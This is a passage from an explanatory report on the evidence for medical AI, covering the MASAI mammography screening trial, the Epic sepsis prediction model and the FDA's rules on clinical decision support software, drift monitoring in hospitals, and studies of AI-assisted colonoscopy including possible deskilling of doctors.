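Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44%. Nearly all of the reduction came from dropping the second reading for examinations with low or intermediate scores. The team did not time the readings, but estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, the reduction would amount to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

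By the end of enrolment, radiologists had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel. The widely quoted 29% increase in detection comes from these rates.

### What "non-inferior" means here

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomised 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. The counts of 82 and 93 come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

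| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (mostly over 20 mm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than standard screening, whereas most trials look for a difference between two methods. An equally good method that needs much less work would be worth having. Failing to find a difference does not show that the new method is as good, because a very small trial will nearly always fail to find one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. They then have to rule out that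 it is worse by more than this margin.

The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the reduced workload into account. At the control group's rate, that is about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Statistics can't determine whether saving radiologists' time justifies this extra risk to the women, which is a matter of judgement.

The result depends on the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data. Anyone can work it out approximately from the two counts, because the groups were almost equal in size:

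1. The ratio is 82/93, or 0.88. Its natural logarithm is −0.126.
2. The standard error of the logarithm is √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.151.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.423 to 0.171.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives ratios from 0.66 to 1.19.

Gommers and colleagues report an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, probably because they used a slightly different method. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The interval also includes 1, the value for no difference. If AI had no effect on interval cancers, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 41% of such trials. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth, so the trial did not establish the reported 12% reduction.

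The trial also passed narrowly. By the same arithmetic, 84 interval cancers in the AI group would have taken the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20, even though the control group had 93. If both groups had 93, the upper end would have been 1.33 and the trial would have failed. To pass with equal counts, it would have needed about 230 interval cancers in each group, and so about two and a half times as many women. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women to give at least an 80% chance of success, which looks optimistic unless AI prevents a good share of interval cancers.

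Proving that AI reduces interval cancers is even harder. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing that the trial "was not powered to show superiority", their secondary hypothesis (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, made a stronger claim in a statement in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, saying that earlier detection had "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screenings. The counts are lower, but even the biggest difference, 43 against 59 for the aggressive subtypes, gives a ratio anywhere from about 0.49 to 1.08, a range that includes 1, or no difference.

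### Higher sensitivity and the risk of overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is stronger evidence of a difference (p = 0.031). Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density, but not for in situ cancers.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening rather than from the fall in interval cancers.

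Altogether, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early could help. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

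The interim results raised some concern about overdiagnosis. Radiologists found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without, and Lång and colleagues suggested that the software might be oversensitive to calcifications, as CAD was. Unlike in Fenton's study of CAD, radiologists also found more invasive cancers with AI, 184 against 165 without it. One expert, quoted by the Science Media Centre, wanted to see the cancers' grades and subtypes, because similar patterns in the two groups would have eased this concern.

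Later analysis showed that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of real benefit, but the evidence is weak because a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms could look much the same.

The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were found early or were harmless. If AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time, and the gap between the two groups' totals should narrow. If the extra cancers were harmless, the gap should persist. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to follow the women into that round. But many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, and the comparison would be harder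 to interpret if women from both groups had it in the next round.

### How far the result applies

All the readings took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. The 16 radiologists were mostly experienced, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. Lång and colleagues accept that less experienced radiologists might do worse. The researchers expect differences between radiologists to matter more than differences between machines or algorithms, but a trial at one centre can't test that.

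Because the control group had two readers, MASAI doesn't show how much Transpara would add for a radiologist who already works alone. It also tested the risk scores, the marks and the recall instructions together, so nobody can yet say which helped. To learn more, the team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms.

The results cover one screening round for each woman, and radiologists used the system for about 20 months. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on AI as they get used to it, which would take longer than that to appear. The trial has no data on deaths from breast cancer, which screening aims to prevent. Fewer interval cancers would be encouraging but would not prove that fewer women die of the disease.

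The researchers also did not test screening without a radiologist. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. Lång said further screening rounds and a cost-effectiveness analysis would be needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

When the final results came out, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported, according to Allegretto. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two large non-randomised studies in which detection also rose, by 17% and 18%. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, researchers on another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found that adding AI as an independent third reader was better than conventional reading. The same women had both kinds of reading, so there were no separate groups in which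 to compare interval cancers afterwards.

### Almost five years for one version of the software

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Reader study published |
| April 2021 | First women enrol in MASAI |
| September 2022 | Safety check on 80,000 women |
| December 2022 | Last women enrol |
| August 2023 | Safety results published |
| December 2024 | Planned end of two-year follow-up; Transpara 2.1 available to clinics |
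| January 2026 | Final results published |

The trial took four years and nine months from first enrolment to final result. Enrolment took 20 months and follow-up another 24. The team might have analysed and published the data faster, but more money or computing power could not have shortened the two-year wait for interval cancers. A maker that waited for such a trial before every update could release a new version only about once every five years.

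MASAI tested version 1.7 of ScreenPoint's Transpara, but version 2.1 reached clinics more than a year before the trial's final results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. The newer version had a higher AUC (0.928 against 0.908) and gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.

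However, radiologists had found those cancers without AI. The update brought no overall improvement for interval cancers, the outcome that mattered in MASAI. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 90 of 200 and version 2.1 to 89, as 23 cancers moved up to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. Under MASAI's rules, these shifts would have changed whether some women's mammograms had one reader or two. The newer version also gave the top score to 31% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25%.

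Larsen and colleagues suggest that the update might lead radiologists to find even more cancers than they did in MASAI. That may be right, but their study could not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores or how many healthy women they would recall.

Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. This would be much faster than a new trial and could catch an update that gives low scores to known cancers. They also say that clinics using AI need a system for monitoring its performance.

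## Sepsis alerts: software that reached hospitals without a regulator's review

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It causes an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used programs for early warning of sepsis, was running in hundreds of US hospitals before independent researchers had tested it thoroughly.

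### Software that came with the hospital's records

Epic Systems makes the electronic record systems in which many US hospitals keep test results, prescriptions and notes. It released its sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of patient data by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

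Hospitals that kept their records with Epic already had the data the model needed, which probably helped it spread. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63, and it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

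*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from Houston, gives the earlier results as a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The software would flag 23 of them and miss 47. It would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

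Epic disputed the study, partly because the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers called that method imprecise but accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The timing matters because a billing code shows that a patient had sepsis, but not the hour it began. The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection and started treatment. Kamran and colleagues later studied 77,582 patients, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. The AUC was 0.62 for scores from before the patients met the criteria for sepsis,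 and lower still for scores from before treatment began, when a warning is most useful because doctors may not yet suspect sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* supports the Michigan result. It pooled three studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, though the results varied widely among hospitals.

### The revised model and the need for local testing

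Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But results differed considerably among the four health systems. For this table, the researchers set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

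| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory caught at 37, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold might catch far fewer cases than it expected. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that start in hospital. That would help explain the weaker results in Michigan and Oregon, where the hospitals take more complicated cases.

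Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour (last row). A hospital can't exclude these patients, and counting them as missed cases would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

The results also depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the new version had an AUC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When researchers count by stay, an alert on Monday is a success if the patient develops sepsis on Friday. But a nurse who checks the patient on Monday may find nothing wrong, and after enough such checks may stop taking the alerts seriously. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts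 for several hours, which means fewer alerts but does not make them more accurate.

Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals check the model on their own patients, plan how staff will sort true alerts from false ones, and silence repeat alerts. Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. The 2026 study did not measure whether the alerts save lives.

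### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, through the De Novo route. It was the first AI tool for sepsis that the agency had authorised, according to MedTech Dive.

Doctors order the ImmunoScore, much like a blood test, for adults they already suspect have sepsis. The program combines up to 22 measurements into a single score and puts the patient in one of four risk categories. Prenosis does not offer it for continuous monitoring or alerts.

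Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. Prenosis trained the program on 2,366 patients and tested it on 746 from three independent hospital sites. The target was an AUC above 0.75, and the program achieved 0.81 or 0.84, depending on how the company combined three physicians' judgements of who had sepsis. Prenosis also had to show that sepsis was more common in each higher risk category.

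Prenosis ran this test on stored data and measured two of the blood proteins in frozen samples, so the test could not show whether the score improves treatment. Comparing the ImmunoScore's AUC with that of Epic's model would be misleading, because the ImmunoScore sorts patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, while Epic's model scores patients throughout the hospital.

The conditions the FDA attached to the authorisation also apply to later products of the same type. Under the order (FDA, 2024), makers must keep training and test data separate, report results by hospital and patient group, and show that users can interpret the output correctly. They must also monitor the software in use, look for the causes of any change in performance, and tell users how well it currently works. This is in addition to the national reporting of device faults, which a later section covers using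 the example of the TruDi surgical navigation system.

### Why only one tool went through review

The ImmunoScore went through review because Prenosis asked for authorisation before selling it. Epic released its model without review, at a time when it was unclear which clinical decision support software counted as a medical device. Congress had exempted some of this software from the definition in December 2016, but the FDA did not settle its reading of the exemption in final guidance until 2022. The amount of evidence does not explain the difference, since the 2026 study of Epic's second version covered about 300 times as many cases as the test of the ImmunoScore.

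In that guidance the FDA said it regarded software that gives a risk score or the probability of a condition as a device. Yet when it authorised the ImmunoScore two years later, hospitals were still using sepsis tools it had not reviewed, as MedTech Dive noted. A hospital can switch on such software without FDA authorisation, so the review requirement is effective only if the maker applies or the agency enforces the law.

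### The four conditions for exemption

FDA (2026), the current guidance, sets out the four conditions in the law. Decision support escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
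3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the advice independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The condition about images keeps mammography and chest X-ray programs under FDA review. The ones about recommendations and independent review caused more dispute.

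In 2022 the FDA took "recommendations" to mean several options, so only software that gave doctors a list rather than a single answer could qualify for the exemption, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The agency also did not count support for urgent decisions as a recommendation.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance, and on 29 January it issued a replacement. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the revision to the Trump administration's emphasis on deregulation. The FDA still holds that software giving one specific answer is a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026)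 notes that the agency has not changed its reading of the law. A future FDA could therefore resume enforcing the rules without action by Congress.

The agency also moved urgency from the condition about recommendations to the one about independent review, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of the advice. These examples come from the guidance and apply only if the software meets the conditions not mentioned.

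| Software | FDA's position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for a patient with asthma | Exempt | Offers options that a doctor can check |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Device, but not enforced | Only one option is appropriate |
| Predicts future risk of heart disease | Device, but not enforced | One score is appropriate, with time to check it |
| Predicts risk of a heart event in the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to check |
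| Ranks depression treatments without giving the full studies behind the ranking | Device | Doctor cannot review the basis |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Device | Gives a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision |

The new policy therefore doesn't exempt a sepsis alarm. A sepsis score that appears on screen without an alarm is harder to classify. At FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said that the agency could choose not to enforce its requirements for a single risk score that met the other conditions, and that use in intensive care did not settle the question by itself.

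### Should software be allowed to give one answer?

Critics of the 2022 rule argued that it made developers invent choices. According to Covington, developers had to build several options into their tools even where clinical guidelines clearly pointed to one. The complaint is reasonable, because adding weak alternatives to a sound recommendation doesn't help a doctor and could lead her to pick one of them. Listing several options probably gave little protection, because the FDA allows ranked lists and a busy doctor can accept the top entry as easily as a single answer.

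The main objection to the change is that doctors may not check the advice. The FDA itself warns that automation bias can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Radiologists in Taplin's study of mammography software were prone to the second error when the software had not marked a lesion.

The condition about independent review only partly addresses this objection. It covers the maker's intent and the information the maker supplies, so software can meet it even if few doctors read the supporting material. The FDA says makers may sometimes need usability testing, but at the March briefing it declined to recommend any particular kind. A reader study that included some deliberately wrong recommendations would show how often doctors catch them.

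The FDA also hasn't defined "clinically appropriate", as both Covington and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) note. In practice, the software's maker will usually be the first to judge what qualifies. If the software recommends one antibiotic when two would be reasonable, or when a different one is the right choice, it falls outside the policy, but the FDA has not reviewed it and may never find out. The change is easiest to defend for software that applies a published guideline, because anyone can compare the advice with the text, and much harder to defend for software that has learnt its own rules from patient records.

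### Where language models fall

The same four conditions apply to a large language model that doctors use for clinical advice. At the March briefing, FDA officials said such software may meet the condition about independent review if it "can sufficiently enable" the professional to check the basis of its recommendations.

Whether the FDA regulates a tool as a medical device therefore depends on the task. If a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and blood results and asks for possible diagnoses, a tool that returns a list and links each suggestion to a current guideline could be exempt. If the tool gives only one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable, the FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules. But if the maker also offers the tool for reading heart tracings, that function counts as a device. So do functions that give advice in an emergency or directly to patients. A general-purpose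 model can do all of these tasks from the same text box.

The FDA's advice on independent review is also hard to apply to language models. The agency recommends that makers describe how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and how its logic applies to the patient. A model can write a plausible explanation for its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it arrived at it. A doctor can still check the answer against the guideline it cites, so there is a stronger case for exempting tools that retrieve and quote accepted sources. In one of the FDA's examples, the new policy does not cover a program that drafts radiology reports if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. The FDA has since set out separate ideas for testing generative AI, which a later section discusses.

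### Drift during the COVID-19 pandemic

Local testing before launch shows how well a model works on the patients of that time. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that alerts rose at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the patients changed.

A rise like this can happen without any change to the software. COVID-19 can cause fever, rapid breathing and low blood oxygen, which also occur in sepsis. Hospitals also postponed routine operations, so a larger share of their remaining patients were seriously ill. A model with fixed weights would flag a higher proportion of these patients than of those it was trained on.

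A rise in alerts is a reason for a hospital to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has become less accurate. Some patients with severe COVID-19 did develop sepsis, and if true cases rise faster than false alarms, the positive predictive value goes up. The alert count is useful because staff know it the same day, while they may need weeks to establish who had sepsis.

### How a hospital can detect drift

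Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a week and its model normally flags 120 of them. If each patient has the same 12% chance of an alert, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 10.3. A control chart plots each week's count against limits set three standard deviations either side of the average, here about 89 and 151. Staff look for a cause when a count falls outside the limits.

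Control charts catch large, sudden jumps, but they are slow to detect a small rise that persists. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this better by adding up the weekly excesses:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's alerts − 120 − 5)

Subtracting 5 stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. This number is half of the smallest lasting rise the hospital wants to detect, here 10 alerts a week. The hospital investigates if the total passes 50, about five standard deviations.

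| Week | Alerts | Alerts minus 125 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 127 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 138 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 133 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 141 | 16 | 39 |
| 6 | 137 | 12 | 51 |

No week reaches the control chart's upper limit of 151, but the cumulative sum passes 50 in week 6. With these settings, each method would give a false warning of rising alerts about once in 14 years. If the true average rose to 137 alerts a week, the cumulative sum would take about five weeks to detect it and the control chart about ten. Holidays and flu seasons make real counts vary more than in this example, so a hospital should set its limits from its own records.

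A hospital can chart other figures the same way, such as the share of patients with missing blood tests or the share of alerts that turn out to be right. The last seems the most useful, but the alerts themselves can distort it.

### When treatment spoils the measurement

Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors who see the alerts give antibiotics early, which prevents sepsis in 10 of those 25. The records now show only 15 cases, so the positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 25% to 15%. A control chart might signal drift, although the model is as accurate as before.

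Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The 2026 study defined sepsis as signs of organ failure together with a suspected infection, which the researchers identified from a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason. The patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. If this happened to 10 of the 75 patients without sepsis, and early treatment prevented no cases, the positive predictive value would appear to rise from 25% to 35%.

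Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results. Recorded sepsis rates stayed at about their historical level after the hospitals switched to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. But alerts from the old version, which the hospitals had already been using, could have affected the historical rates too. The team also repeated the analysis using only scores from before a doctor had first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (another sign of suspected sepsis). The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version wasn't merely detecting decisions that doctors had already made.

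The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Withholding alerts from a random sample of patients would also give a clean comparison, but staff who believe the alerts save lives may refuse to do it. A hospital has the best chance of measuring the software's performance without distortion if it runs the software silently before first turning the alerts on.

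## AI in colonoscopy: benefit in trials and the effect on doctors' own skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen while withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss some of them, so several companies sell software that analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the English health service, describes the software's purpose as helping doctors find polyps they might otherwise miss. The doctor decides whether the box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it.

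The AI used in colonoscopy is computer-aided detection software, like that used in mammography in the 1990s, but researchers have tested it far more thoroughly. More than 40 randomised trials have compared colonoscopy with and without it, and overall, doctors found more adenomas with it. The trials did not show whether fewer patients get cancer. A study from Poland has raised the possibility that after doctors start using the software, they find fewer adenomas without it than they did before.

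### What the trials found

The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have a high rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, gives pooled results from 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients.

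| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Detection rate for advanced growths | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Detection rate for polyps with no cancer risk | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of adenomas missed (six studies) | 35% | 16% |
| Average inspection time | 9.7 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 8 more patients per 100 than doctors working without it, but they found advanced growths, the kind most likely to become cancer, in only about one more patient per 100. They also found a larger number of harmless polyps, which doctors often remove anyway. In most of the trials, doctors knew whether the software was on, which may have affected how hard they looked.

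The benefit varies by product and by doctor. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials and found that Olympus's ENDO-AID raised the detection rate by 26% in relative terms and Medtronic's GI Genius by 15%. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Taiwanese trial of 1,356 people in which the doctors already found many adenomas. The trial showed only that computer-assisted colonoscopy was non-inferior. Detection rose significantly in one exploratory subgroup, where the extra adenomas were mostly tiny.

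### Why expert panels disagreed

In March 2025, an international panel advised in the BMJ against routine use of computer-aided detection in colonoscopy. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, found no trial that had measured cancer itself. The panel therefore relied on a computer model that simulated 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years.

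| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 more to 688 more |

The model predicts about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is much more certain than the benefit, so the panel made a weak recommendation against the software. The model may also overestimate how many cancers the software prevents. It uses the observed link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers, but a doctor with a high rate may be more careful in general and find dangerous growths too. Software that mainly finds extra tiny adenomas could raise the rate by the same amount but prevent fewer cancers.

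The European society's panel had the same evidence and voted 13 to 6 for the software, also as a weak recommendation. It considered only screening and follow-up of earlier polyps, whereas the BMJ panel also covered patients with symptoms. But the panels disagreed mainly because the BMJ panel gave more weight to avoiding anxiety and repeat examinations, while the European panel gave more weight to a small, uncertain chance of avoiding cancer. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way, citing very low certainty about the effects on cancer and deaths in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*.

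### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to doctors when the software is off, which these panels' estimates do not cover. The study took place at four Polish centres in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in colonoscopy. The centres installed ENDO-AID between 25 November and 14 December 2021. It then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

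The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI software was installed with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, to give doctors time to get used to the software. This left 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

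The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The true drop could therefore be small or very large. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, but these are rare and the study was too small to measure their rate precisely.

Subtracting the earlier counts from each centre's total shows how uneven the fall was.

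| Centre | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the drop would be 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.6. Leaving out the most striking centre after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but it shows how much the result depends on a few doctors. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues accept that rates at the best centres may partly have drifted back towards the average. The main confidence interval also treats the 1,443 procedures as independent, but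 as in reader studies, more cases cannot make up for a small number of doctors.

### Other explanations for the fall

Doctors were busier in the second period. The centres performed 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second (with and without AI), not counting the first 100 at each centre in the second period. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that doctors may have paid less attention to each examination. However, Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed slots to patients on their waiting lists. Total workload therefore probably rose by less than these figures suggest. The study had no data on inspection times, which would have shown whether doctors hurried.

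The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The later group was slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so there could still be important differences between the groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

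In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). If the patients and doctors had stayed the same and the software had worked as well as in the pooled trials, the rate should have been about 34%. The rates with and without the software could both have been low because these patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had become less attentive, by enough to cancel out the software's benefit. The study can't separate these explanations, because the choice between AI and no AI was random only after installation.

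Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But their experience also makes it hard to believe that they lost a skill built up over decades so quickly. Reduced attention seems more plausible, and the researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study with Budzyń, was surprised by the result and suspected overreliance (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2025). Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

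If the software did cause the fall, some of the randomised trials may have overstated its benefit. They used unassisted colonoscopy to represent normal care, but doctors who switch between working with and without AI may do worse without it than doctors who have never used it. Part of the measured gain would then come from worse results in the comparison group.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

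A Norwegian trial tested whether any effect of the software remains after doctors stop using it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of GI Genius. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

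| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

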